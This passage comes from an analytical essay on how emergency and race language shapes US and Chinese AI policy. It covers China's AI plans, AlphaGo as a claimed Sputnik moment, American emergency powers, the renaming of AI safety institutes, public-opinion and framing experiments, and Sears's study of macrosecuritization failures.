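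Zeng's earlier work, *China's Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2020), explains why Beijing has to persuade anyone. It describes a system in which provinces control much of their own economic policy and compete with each other for money and talent. The central government issues vague slogans, and local officials adapt them to projects they already wanted. By the end of 2016, 14 provinces had announced 20 AI plans. All 14 issued more after the national plan of July 2017, and many of the new plans were modified versions of the old ones, which Zeng calls "old wine in a new bottle".

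This helps answer Stritzel's question about who the audience is when the speaker is an autocrat. In Zeng's account, the audience includes provincial officials and company executives, who accept the claim by relabeling their projects and applying for funds. But a governor who repeats a slogan about national security to get a subsidy may not believe it, and Zeng found that these local actors mostly wanted economic gains and had little awareness of geopolitics.

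Other scholars think Beijing has since tightened its control. Bartley (2025), in *China's AI Development Trajectory*, argues that the Party now presses local governments and private firms to serve national security goals. Liu and Tan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Authority*, date a "comprehensive securitization" of Chinese science policy to 2012, before any of the provincial AI plans that Zeng counted for 2015 and 2016. Wu (2025), in *Techno-Federalism*, still sees local governments as pivotal in testing AI policy. These views are compatible if Beijing has gained more control over goals while leaving the provinces to work out the methods.

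### Was AlphaGo China's Sputnik moment?

In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go, a board game played in China for thousands of years. More than 280 million people in China watched. In May 2017, AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the Chinese player then ranked first in the world. Two months later, China's cabinet, the State Council, published a national plan to lead the world in AI by 2030.

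Many writers have called AlphaGo China's Sputnik moment. Ding (2018), in *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, traces the phrase to two professors who had advised on China's AI plan and spoke to The New York Times. Quartz noted at the time that the newspaper didn't name them. Kai-Fu Lee, who ran a venture capital fund in Beijing, later made the comparison famous in a book. He was describing the mood in the city's technology district more than the State Council's reasoning.

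The dates support only a weak version of the claim. Ke Jie lost his last game six weeks before officials completed the plan, too late to have inspired it. The 2016 match is a better candidate, but four months later, in July, the government announced 15 scientific megaprojects for 2030, none of them on AI. It added "Artificial Intelligence 2.0" as a sixteenth in February 2017. The idea came from the Chinese Academy of Engineering, and Pan (2016), in *Heading toward Artificial Intelligence 2.0*, justified it by China's social needs and changes in the information environment. Ding also found signs that Chinese planners used American AI strategy as a reference point. AlphaGo probably helped the plan's supporters, but they had several other arguments, and many provinces were already ahead of them.

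China's handling of the Ke Jie match doesn't look like an attempt to mobilize the public either. According to Axios' *China declares AI war with U.S* (2017), the government blocked live coverage of his defeat. After Sputnik, by contrast, Lyndon Johnson held months of public hearings about American failures. South Korea reacted more like the United States did in 1957, pledging about 1 trillion won for AI research after Lee's defeat.

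The plan, in DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), calls AI "a new focus of international competition" and mentions national security many times. It also acknowledges that China lagged in chips, basic theory and talent. But its numerical targets are economic: a core AI industry worth 150 billion yuan by 2020, 400 billion by 2025 and 1 trillion by 2030. It discusses opportunity at least as much as danger, and it doesn't claim that China's survival is at stake.

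In *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (2017), Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, who helped translate the plan, disagreed somewhat about its meaning. Creemers compared it to a wish list for Santa, with some phrases included only to soothe rival agencies. Triolo and Webster saw in it an attempt by the declining Ministry of Science and Technology to stay relevant. Kania took the competitive language more seriously and pointed to the plan's provisions for sharing technology between civilian and military institutions. New America's *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* reports that the State Council chose the science ministry to lead implementation. This is how a government handles an industrial priority rather than an emergency.

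Americans, however, could take the plan as a sign that a race was under way. Axios put "AI war" in its headline. An essay published by the Council on Foreign Relations argued that China had understood AlphaGo as its Sputnik, a comparison that came from two anonymous professors, and that the United States therefore needed a similar surge of focus and money.

### China since ChatGPT

OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 was a more serious shock. Zeng (2025) argues in *ChatGPT as a security threat* that the release worried Chinese leaders because China seemed to be falling behind and because a chatbot could spread ideas that threatened the Party. The first fear was a reason to help Chinese companies move faster, while the second was a reason to restrain them.

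In April 2023, Chinese regulators published draft rules that would have required companies to guarantee the truth and accuracy of all their training data and outputs, which was practically impossible. Scholars objected publicly and companies such as Baidu lobbied quietly, and the final version in July was much softer. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, see this as part of a cycle that began in 2017, in which Chinese leaders loosen control to promote growth when they feel technologically weak and tighten it when they feel strong.

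If this is right, news of a rival's success tends to weaken AI regulation in China, much as American politicians used R1 to argue against regulation at home. But China's economy was also weak. Growth had fallen to 3.1% in 2022 and youth unemployment reached 21.3% in June 2023, so the government had reasons to help companies whether or not ChatGPT had alarmed it. Singer and Sheehan describe 2025 as the first time since 2017 that technological confidence and economic growth moved in opposite directions, which makes it hard to say what their cycle implies now.

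Since then, China's leaders have added AI to their plans for disasters while also pushing for faster adoption. In February 2025 the Party and the State Council issued a revised national emergency response plan that names AI safety alongside hazards such as epidemics and cyberattacks. At a Politburo session in April, Xi Jinping urged a national mobilization for self-reliance and called for systems to monitor AI technology, give early warning of risks and respond to emergencies. The Party's proposals for the 2026–2030 five-year plan listed AI, biology, nuclear technology and space among the new fields in which China should strengthen its national security. One article of the amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, both supports AI research and calls for better risk monitoring.

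"Emergency" in these documents mostly means preparing to handle accidents, as a government prepares for floods. This is closer to risk framing than to threat framing, and other countries would benefit if the preparation kept an AI accident from spreading. But it doesn't amount to restraint in the race, since the same leaders were calling for Chinese chips and rapid deployment.

Public opinion may complicate this policy. In July 2026 a column in Semafor described widespread anxiety about AI in China, and called it the first time in living memory that a new technology had caused apprehension there rather than enthusiasm. If that is accurate, the public that Zeng thought Beijing was trying to mobilize may now want the government to protect them from AI as well as win the competition over it.

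### A national emergency about a rival's progress

On August 9, 2023, Biden declared a national emergency over other countries' progress in AI, advanced chips and quantum technology. Executive Order 14105, *Addressing United States Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products* (2023), refers to "countries of concern", and its annex names only China, including Hong Kong and Macau. Biden found that China was using American investment to develop technologies for its military and intelligence services. He was also concerned that American investors bring management help, contacts and prestige along with their money.

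The order fits securitization theory almost exactly. The president identified an adversary, called its progress an "unusual and extraordinary threat" and claimed special powers. But the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 required those words, because it lets a president block foreign transactions only after declaring an emergency over such a threat from abroad. Scholars call this kind of language the grammar of security. Since the law required it here, it shows which power the president wanted and not necessarily how frightened he was.

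The process that followed was slow and legalistic. Biden told the Treasury to write rules, with public notice and comment, that would ban some investments and require investors to report others. The rules took effect on January 2, 2025, almost 17 months after the declaration. They ban American investment in Chinese developers of AI systems trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, or 10²⁴ for systems trained mainly on biological data. The Treasury can exempt deals that are in the national interest and can force an investor to sell a prohibited stake.

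American presidents declare such emergencies often and rarely end them quickly. The Brennan Center, a legal research institute, lists the emergency Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in 1979, which Trump continued in November 2025. Trump also continued the emergency over AI, chips and quantum technology in August 2025 (*Continuation of the National Emergency*, 2025). That December Congress put investment restrictions of this kind into the annual defense bill, which moved the issue from emergency handling into ordinary law. The policy remained competitive and in some respects became broader.

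Export controls on chips are probably the American measure that has affected Chinese AI most. The Commerce Department imposed them under a permanent law from 2018 that doesn't require an emergency, through the kind of administrative routine that the Paris School studies.

### Emergency powers used for oversight

Less than three months after declaring the investment emergency, Biden used another security law, the Defense Production Act, to learn about dangers from American AI. Congress passed the act in 1950 so the president could direct industry during the Korean War. It also lets the government demand information from companies without the president first declaring an emergency.

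Biden's AI order of October 2023 invoked the Defense Production Act to require reports from any company training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ if it used mainly biological data. The companies had to describe their training plans, how they protected the model's weights, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do something harmful. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report those too. The order also used a national emergency declared in 2015 over cyberattacks as the legal basis for a proposed rule that American cloud companies report foreign customers who trained powerful models.

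Reporting duties like these are normal in other industries, but their legal basis here was unusual. Congress hadn't given any regulator authority over advanced AI, so Biden used a statute written for wartime production. Some Republicans objected that he was stretching it to regulate a civilian industry.

Biden's order also didn't define how much risk was acceptable, a gap that Khlaaf and Myers West see across AI policy. They distinguish measuring a risk, which is a job for technical experts, from deciding how much risk is acceptable, which in a democracy belongs to elected representatives and regulators. The order required companies to hand over test results but set no level of danger at which the government would stop a model, so officials could have learned that a system was dangerous and still had no rule for what to do next.

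Trump revoked Biden's 2023 AI order, which provided for oversight of American companies, on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. The Commerce Department had proposed a rule to make the companies' reports regular but never finished it. Trump later renewed another of Biden's 2023 security measures, which was aimed at China. The difference suggests that oversight based on emergency powers may be fragile without support in Congress, where both parties favored limits on investment in China.

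### The energy emergency

On the same day, Trump declared a national energy emergency. The order doesn't mention AI by name, but it warns that demand from "the next generation of technology" will worsen an energy shortage, and it links a reliable power supply to the country's ability to stay ahead in innovation. It directs agencies to use any lawful emergency powers to speed up energy projects, and to recommend using the Defense Production Act where they see a need.

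The next day, at the launch of the Stargate AI data center project, Trump said he would use emergency declarations to help the companies build the power plants they needed. In April 2025 he signed another order, on grid reliability, that named AI data centers as a cause of surging electricity demand. The Energy Department then used emergency powers under a separate law, the Federal Power Act, to keep some old coal plants running past their planned closing dates.

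AI was one reason for the declaration, but perhaps not the main one. Trump had campaigned on producing more oil and gas, and the order's definition of energy leaves out wind and solar power, which developers can often build faster than gas plants. That exclusion would have been odd if the overriding goal had been to supply data centers.

The declaration also met opposition. In February 2025 the Senate voted 52 to 47 to reject a resolution ending the emergency, with Republicans against the resolution and Democrats for it. In May, 15 states sued, arguing that no emergency existed and that federal agencies were using the declaration to skip environmental reviews. The relevant audience was divided, but a president can keep an emergency in force without majority support as long as Congress lacks the votes to end it.

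Taken together, the American measures show that emergency powers don't belong to one side of the argument about AI.

| Measure | Legal power | New emergency declared? | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Export controls on chips (2022)** | Export Control Reform Act | No | Slowing a rival |
| **Limits on investment in China (2023)** | International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Yes | Slowing a rival |
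| **Reports on powerful models (2023)** | Defense Production Act | No | Oversight of American developers |
| **Proposed reports on foreign cloud customers (2023)** | International Emergency Economic Powers Act | No, it used one from 2015 | Oversight and slowing a rival |
| **Energy emergency (2025)** | National Emergencies Act and other laws | Yes | More energy, partly for AI |

### From safety institutes to security institutes

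Britain and the United States both set up AI safety institutes in late 2023 to test advanced models, and both renamed them in 2025, by which time the political mood had changed. At a summit in Paris that February, Vice President JD Vance told other governments that hand-wringing about safety wouldn't win the AI future. Neither the United States nor Britain signed the closing declaration.

Days later, at the Munich Security Conference, the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. It would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. It would also set up a team with the Home Office on criminal misuse. The institute kept testing models before and after release and studying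 whether people could lose control of AI systems. In July 2025 it launched an international fund for research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend.

The American change went further. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He said people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. The center's new tasks included comparing American systems with those of adversaries, looking for backdoors and hidden foreign influence in foreign models, and opposing "burdensome" regulation of American technology by other governments. But the center stayed within the same standards agency, continued to work with companies through voluntary agreements, and still tested whether models could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons.

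In September 2025 the center published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models, which it found less capable and less secure than leading American ones. Agents built on a DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents built on the American models. Lutnick presented the results as a reason not to rely on foreign AI. The evaluation had a competitive purpose, but its findings were useful to anyone deciding whether to install the model, including companies in China.

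The British and American governments had both shifted their institutes' stated focus toward deliberate misuse by criminals and hostile states, and the American institute now had an explicit role in competition. The tests changed less, because a model that can help someone attack a power grid is a concern whatever the institute is called. China's counterpart is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) describe in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*. Its official English name uses "safety", but the Chinese word, *anquan*, means both "safety" and "security", so a Chinese translator could render the British institute's old and new names identically.

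## Does race language cause the competition or describe it?

People who call AI a race between the United States and China may be describing a competition that would exist anyway, or they may be helping to create one. If they are helping to create it, calmer language could slow the competition. If states and companies compete because AI is useful to them, calmer language would change little and might leave a country less prepared.

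Even early critics of race language thought it was partly accurate. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, distinguished the risks of the race narrative from those of an actual race. But they wrote that the language reflected real changes, since companies were competing for a limited pool of talented researchers and China had announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI.

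### How a fiction could come true

Ó hÉigeartaigh went further in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), concluding that the story of China racing America to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*). *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) reproduces a fuller version of this argument. A race needs at least two competitors trying to win, and the stronger claims about a race come almost entirely from the West. On this account, the race to AGI is mostly between American companies.

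Werner (2024), in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, explains how a fictional race could become real. AI companies that warn about China are mainly addressing American officials, but Chinese leaders hear them too. If those leaders believe that a country left behind in AI will be dominated forever, they have reason to spend heavily on catching up or, if they think they can't catch up, to stop everyone's progress, for example by disrupting the production of advanced chips. Americans would then take either reaction as proof that the warnings were right.

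A little direct evidence suggests that race language affects debate in China. Samm Sacks, a researcher at New America, was at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the White House published its AI Action Plan, which opens by saying that the United States is in a race for global dominance. According to Transformer, a Chinese participant at one meeting said this made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is only one person's remark, but it is about the effect of words rather than of chip controls.

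Something similar may have happened in Washington. In The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, Paul Triolo recalls that in 2021 and 2022 people working on AI policy wanted to prevent AI misuse in general. He says their focus then shifted to China, as an authoritarian state that could misuse AI or reach AGI first, and the export controls of October 2022 followed. Jason Matheny, whom Transformer connects with those controls, had earlier studied threats to humanity's survival at Oxford. If Triolo is right, this is a real case of a danger signal turning into a race signal inside a government. But an official could have worried about both catastrophe and China from the start, and chip controls partly address both worries.

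Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, leaves aside the question of whether there is a race. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* he asks whether giving up safety rules would help a country win one. He calls the belief that it would the "Regulation Sacrifice" and identifies three assumptions behind it:

- **A lead would last.** Abiri replies that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months.
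- **Rules slow companies down a lot.** He argues that clear rules often help companies by reducing uncertainty, though he notes that much of the research on this concerns environmental regulation.
- **Moving faster makes a country safer.** He expects the opposite, because without oversight the same systems would help hostile states and terrorists with cyberattacks, disinformation and biological weapons.

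Abiri thinks the belief survives because it suits companies that want less oversight and politicians who want a simple story. Each country then uses the other's deregulation as an excuse to deregulate further.

The shrinking gap supports Abiri's advice, since it makes little sense to give up safety rules for a lead that lasts a few months. But it also supports the people he criticizes, because it means China is a serious competitor. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, a small gap also gives competitors a reason to skimp on safety.

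### The case that rivalry comes first

On the opposing view, AI offers military and economic gains that no large country would pass up, and companies would pursue the profits even if nobody mentioned China. The historian Ferguson (2026) describes two barely controlled races, one between a handful of companies and one between two superpowers, and thinks only money and physical limits constrain them. Both races would be visible even if nobody talked about them, because Chinese officials can see American data centers going up and American engineers can download Chinese models.

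American officials also seem to have believed in the race themselves. In January 2025 Axios reporters wrote, in a passage quoted by Transformer, that every background conversation with President Biden's top officials "came back to China." This doesn't prove what the officials thought, since they were still talking to journalists, but it is some evidence that they weren't talking about China only to win over the public.

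Warnings about China can also be accurate. Chan (2026), a Brookings Institution researcher who testified to a House committee in April, said the best Chinese models trailed the best American ones by several months or more. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) reports that Chinese laboratories have narrowed the gap despite having much less computing power, and that some of their training methods have become industry standards. So a warning in 2024 that China would stay close behind was accurate, unlike a claim that it was about to pull ahead.

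Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* makes the best-known argument that the United States should race. It starts from the idea that AI systems will soon be able to do AI research, so AGI could quickly lead to superintelligence. Whoever had superintelligence first would gain a decisive military advantage, and a dictatorship that had it might stay in power forever. Aschenbrenner expected the Chinese Communist Party to realize this and make an all-out effort, so he wanted the United States to spend around a trillion dollars on computing and power plants.

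In this argument, the danger of AI is itself a reason to race, because only a country with a comfortable lead can slow down at the critical moment to make its systems safe without being overtaken. Aschenbrenner also thought that a strong lead would let Washington negotiate an international safety regime on its own terms.

Armstrong and colleagues' model partly supports Aschenbrenner. A bigger lead allows more caution, but the gain disappears if the effort to build that lead raises enmity in the same proportion. Whether his plan makes AI safer therefore depends on how China reacts to it, which is what Werner worries about.

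Matthew Rendall and his co-authors raise other objections in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. China might start a war to keep the United States from getting far ahead. An American monopoly on superintelligence could help someone become a dictator in the United States. And a lead improves safety only if the leading country uses it for that purpose, while the Trump administration has talked about dominance and shown little interest in whether superintelligence would be under control. Aschenbrenner could reply that these are reasons to elect better leaders rather than to let China catch up. But his plan would still have to work under whichever government was in power when superintelligence arrived.

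### Is China racing for the same thing?

A third view is that the two countries do compete, but for different things. Chan told Congress that Chinese policymakers want to use AI throughout the economy, from factories to hospitals, and aren't trying to achieve AGI. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* argues that Chinese developers are racing in other ways, and Chan lists three: making models more efficient, getting more people to use them, and building AI into physical products such as robots and cars.

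Chinese policy documents mostly support the claim that China is not racing to build AGI. According to Transformer, the AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive AI strategy, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. The five-year plan released in March 2026 says only that China will explore ways of developing general AI. The government also hasn't tried to gather the country's computing power in one place, which it would probably have to do for a serious national AGI project. The heads of DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu AI have all said they want to build AGI, so the claim is true of the state but not of every Chinese company.

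It is less clear why China has these priorities. A company that can't buy enough advanced chips will concentrate on efficiency, whatever it would prefer. Chan attributes the difference both to such constraints and to Beijing's own aims. The American Affairs article warns American readers against assuming that China is merely settling for second best, but also calls Beijing's desire for international leadership in AI "beyond dispute."

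Chips are the area where China's behavior looks most like a race. Chan compares China's effort to build a self-sufficient chip industry to the Manhattan Project, and the latest five-year plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to overcome foreign export controls. Huawei expects to make 750,000 of its newest AI chips in 2026. The chip effort is the closest Chinese AI policy comes to the exceptional measures described in securitization theory. It also makes China's current goals a poor guide to its future ones, because a government with plenty of chips might become more interested in AGI.

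Different goals don't rule out a security dilemma either. Chan notes that China's military and security agencies have long wanted AI for both attack and defense, and an American planner can't easily tell which purpose a new system serves. In the podcast *Why Washington fears China's open source AI*, Chan himself described AI as a contest between nations over global power and influence.

People can also easily mistake competition between companies for competition between countries. Bennett School of Public Policy's *The AI Arms Race and economic security* (2026) points out that the leading AI companies, which are American and Chinese, are in a nearly zero-sum fight for market share. Several countries, by contrast, can get richer at once from a technology with so many uses. That is a good argument about economic growth, but it applies less well to military power, where one country's gain can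 easily be another's loss.

### What each view predicts

The three views lead to different expectations, which can be roughly checked against events so far.

| | Language comes first | Rivalry comes first | Different goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Timing** | China speeds up after Americans start talking about a race | Both countries start when AI looks useful, whatever anyone says | Each country follows its own economic plans |
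| **Spending** | China moves money into AGI as race talk spreads | Both countries spend all they can on the most capable systems | America spends on the most capable systems, China on adoption and chips |
| **Policy** | Washington drops safety rules even if China's abilities haven't changed | Washington consistently denies China useful technology | China responds to pressure by protecting its industry, without an AGI program |

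Rivalry seems to have come before the race language. Transformer dates American fears of losing an AI race to 2017 and says they began with China's national AI plan, so the plan can't have been a response to them. China had set out to lead the world in chips in 2014, but Chan says two sets of American restrictions later accelerated that effort. The first, during Trump's first term, cut Huawei off from its chip manufacturer, and the second was Biden's controls of 2022 and 2023. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes American controls and Chinese responses as a snowball effect.

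There is good evidence of a feedback loop, but China was reacting mainly to restrictions rather than speeches. Words may have mattered earlier. In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence warned about China's progress and called for tighter controls on chipmaking equipment, and the Biden administration imposed sweeping controls the next year. This sequence fits Liu and Widder's cycle of talk and measures better than the idea that talk alone provokes a rival.

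The spending figures fit the different-goals view best. Alibaba plans to invest $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year. Microsoft spent more than four times that annual amount in 2025, and Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together plan to spend $650 billion in 2026. These figures leave out other Chinese companies and state funds, including a new $138 billion venture fund whose main targets include robotics and other AI hardware. But the figures show no sign of a Chinese crash program for AGI, nearly two years after Aschenbrenner predicted one. Rendall and his co-authors say only that China isn't *yet* racing, so the self-fulfilling view could still prove right.

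American AI spending also comes overwhelmingly from companies. Transformer reports that the Pentagon's AI budget request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Contractors used the threat from China to argue for the increase, but the 2024 request is less than 0.3% of what the four big technology companies plan to spend in 2026. These companies would probably spend most of that money even if nobody in Washington talked about China, because they are competing with each other for customers.

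Race language seems to matter most in policy, though even there it often fails. In 2024 a website funded by Andreessen Horowitz urged Californians to oppose a bill on safety testing, arguing that it would let China take the lead. A year later, according to Lawfare, lobbyists and advertisements used the same argument to support a moratorium on state AI laws, but the Senate removed the moratorium from the budget bill.

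The rivalry-first view has more trouble explaining why Washington loosened its chip controls. Transformer's suggested explanation is that several of Trump's advisers doubt AGI is close, so they define winning as having the world run on American technology, and selling chips abroad serves that goal. Biden's officials also spoke of a race, but they took it as a reason to keep the chips away from China. Race language alone therefore can't explain either policy.

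Lawfare also questions the race metaphor, arguing that AI competition has no finish line. This is a fair objection to plans that depend on reaching AGI first. But the nuclear arms race had no finish line either, and it was still dangerous and expensive.

### What experiments on framing have found

Experiments can show whether a message changes people's minds, which historical cases rarely can. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe ran an early one on 2,000 American adults in 2018 and published it the next year in GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*. They told everyone that, according to leading analysts, an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. They then gave some people, chosen at random, one of three short news articles:

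- **National advantage:** the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead of China, with a quotation from a senior National Security Council official.
- **Danger of an arms race:** the race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, with a quotation from Elon Musk.
- **Common humanity:** the race could increase the same risk, with a quotation from Stephen Hawking about using AI for the good of all people.

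Everyone then rated two statements. The first was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. The second was that it should work hard to cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some advantages.

Only the article about the danger of an arms race made a difference, reducing agreement with military investment by 27%, according to the chapter on the experiment, although GovAI calls the decrease slight in its summary. None of the articles significantly changed support for cooperation. People didn't see the two policies as opposites, since their answers to the two statements were almost uncorrelated (−0.05).

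The nationalist article didn't increase support for military AI, and the article with Musk's warning about danger reduced it. This is evidence against the idea that warnings make the public want to race. But the Hawking article contained a similar warning and had no effect, so Musk's name or the exact wording may have mattered. The reduction could also be due to chance. With three articles and two statements, there were six comparisons, and even if none of the articles had any effect, there would be roughly a one-in-four chance that at least one comparison would be statistically significant at the 5% level.

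The experiment can't show what happens when people first hear about an arms race, because even those who read no article had been told about one. It covers only one step between warning and rivalry, the decision that a capability is worth having, and its participants were ordinary Americans rather than officials. The warning was also about war between the two countries, not about an AI system that escapes control.

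Later studies test other links, less directly. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries and asked them to choose between regulations with randomly varied features. It didn't vary race language. Support for regulation was highest in China, Britain and the United States. People who saw AI as a high risk were more likely to support regulation, although this is only a correlation.

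A much smaller experiment concerns the last link, a rival's reaction. *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a test with 42 people from a LessWrong channel on Telegram. About half of them first imagined being the American president and learning that China had made a breakthrough in AI. All of them then estimated how likely the two countries were to cooperate in four ways. Imagining this crisis may have made cooperation seem more likely. With so few people, all from one online community, the test is very weak evidence even about what Americans expect, and it can't show how a government would act.

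### What the public wants

Opinion polls suggest that Americans want to lead in AI but would not sacrifice everything else to do so. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports a spring 2025 survey in which 2,000 people rated the importance of American leadership from 0 to 10. 72% gave it at least a 6, and 37% gave it a 10. In July 2026, Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reported that 43% called American leadership extremely or very important.

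The answers look different when pollsters mention a tradeoff. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* found in April 2026 that most voters preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead. In a June poll of 1,007 likely voters, AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) found that respondents preferred mandatory safety standards to every alternative in a series of forced choices. Support for oversight persisted when the institute worded several questions in more than one way. A poll reported by Jones (2026), in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*, had similar results, but it came from a coalition of artists who want protection from AI.

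RAND's survey also somewhat supports the view that rivalry comes first. People who knew more about AI cared more about American leadership, but they weren't more worried about Chinese leadership. RAND concludes that the worry comes from how Americans see China in general rather than from fears about AI. If so, the hostility that race language draws on already existed, and toning down talk about AI would remove only part of it.

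Americans do seem to overestimate China, however. Three times as many told Pew Research Center that China was ahead in AI as said the United States was, though many weren't sure. The DeepSeek shock can't be the only cause, because in the 2018 survey 52% already rated China's AI research above average or the best in the world, while only 46% said the same of America's. GovAI suggested that news stories about China catching up might be responsible, and warned that exaggerating China's abilities could make tensions worse.

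Even a message that changed public opinion might not change policy. Most voters in these polls wanted stricter rules, yet the Trump administration has made removing rules a central part of its AI policy. Officials can also misread the public, as they did after Sputnik. None of these studies surveyed the people who write export controls or fund laboratories, whose reactions matter most for the later steps in the chain.

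### Who gains from race language?

Many businesses stand to gain from talk of a race. Transformer reports that Palantir and Scale AI, which sell AI to the military, used the threat from China to press for a bigger Pentagon budget. In the same period Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion, and Scale won one worth $249 million. OpenAI's submission to the AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times and invoked it in every proposal, including one for looser copyright rules on training data. Soon after calling for a vast expansion of computing power, Aschenbrenner started a fund that invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centers.

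Companies with opposite interests also use the same language. At an event covered by Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that selling advanced chips to China was "mortgaging our future as a country." Lisa Su, the head of the chipmaker AMD, agreed that the most advanced chips should be controlled but saw an opportunity in spreading American technology abroad. Each supported the policy that suited their company, since Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and AMD sells chips, and each presented it as good for the country.

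But a person with something to gain can still be right. Werner thinks race language is dangerous, but she also thinks Amodei and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, sincerely believe AI is a winner-take-all contest. She accepts that companies might reasonably raise the alarm if China were making an all-out effort while Washington lagged behind, but in 2024 she thought the evidence showed China about a year behind.

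The critics aren't entirely disinterested or independent either. Transformer gets most of its funding from a foundation that also funded some of the think tanks it describes as shaping Biden's chip policy. Its article draws on a paper that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote, and two of Rendall's co-authors also wrote *Against racing to AGI*. Several works that doubt the race therefore represent fewer independent judgments than their number suggests.

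A speaker's motives matter most when nobody else can check the claim. Anyone could download R1 and test it, so it hardly mattered who praised it, but outsiders can't test claims about secret programs. In 2017, according to a New Yorker report cited by Transformer, Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. Rendall and his co-authors compare today's lobbying to past cases in which groups with inside information and a stake in the outcome exaggerated foreign threats. The Air Force's missile estimates after Sputnik were one such case, and they were corrected only with evidence from a spy satellite.

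## Can a shared danger bring rivals together?

Some scholars think that whether emergency language about AI is harmful depends on who the speaker says is in danger. When an official says that AI threatens the United States, listeners look for the country behind the threat, but describing AI as a threat to humanity makes every country's laboratories part of the problem, including those in the official's own country.

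A government that mainly fears the technology feels safer when both countries slow down, so it has a reason to accept inspectors and to treat its rival as a partner. If it mainly feared China, it would feel safer with each month it gained on China. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, a message that presents the technology as the main danger would make the competitors see AI as more dangerous without making them more hostile to each other, and the one in the lead would take more precautions.

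But claims about national security tend to crowd out claims about the security of humanity. Armies, spy agencies and defense committees exist to respond to threats from other countries, and no comparable institutions protect humanity as a whole. National security measures such as secrecy and military buildups also make it harder for states to agree on mutual limits. Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, argues that great-power rivalry has shaped the language of national security in ways that justify nuclear deterrence and obscure the question of humanity's survival. He adds that this defeats the purpose of national security, since no nation would survive the collapse of civilization.

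### Nathan Sears's cases

Nathan Sears, a Canadian political scientist who died in 2023, studied why great powers rarely act together against dangers to everyone. His dissertation, *Great Power Rivalry and Macrosecuritization Failure*, examines three attempts in detail: international control of atomic energy (1942–1946), the Biological Weapons Convention (1968–1972) and AI (since 2014). It covers seven others briefly.

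Sears counted four of the ten as at least partial successes: biological weapons, the spread of nuclear weapons, nuclear winter and the ozone hole. The failures were control of atomic energy, a ban on nuclear weapons, global warming, the more recent "climate emergency", biodiversity loss and AI. By his definition, macrosecuritization fails when someone with a reasonable claim to be heard warns of a threat to humanity's survival and proposes a way to avert it, but states don't do enough to reduce the danger. This is a stricter test than the Copenhagen School's, which requires only that the audience accept the claim.

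His explanation is that the great powers have to agree, because no world government can act for them. Within each power, people who describe a danger to humanity compete with people who describe a danger to the nation. Sears identified three conditions that affect who wins:

- **The balance of power:** whether the distribution of power among states is stable.
- **Domestic groups:** what those who raise the alarm at home want, and how much influence they have.
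- **Leaders' beliefs:** what the people in charge personally think the threat is.

Macrosecuritization fails when these conditions lead the great powers to fear each other more than they fear the common danger.

Sears's coding is open to dispute. Haydn Belfield, a colleague at Cambridge, asks in his tribute *Nathan Sears* (2023) whether the Biological Weapons Convention should count as a success, since the Soviet Union cheated and built the largest biological weapons program in history. He also suggests that Sears could have included the limits on anti-missile defenses as an example of cooperation. In *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024) judge that no attempt to macrosecuritize nuclear weapons or climate change has succeeded, whereas Sears counted two of the nuclear cases as successes.

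The ten cases also provide less evidence than ten independent cases would, because four concern nuclear weapons and two concern the climate. The successes shared a framing, but in each of them the great powers also gave up little that they valued. Biological weapons were unreliable, industry could replace the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, and the nonproliferation treaty let the existing nuclear powers keep their arsenals. Leaders may talk about humanity when restraint requires little sacrifice, and about the nation when it requires a lot.

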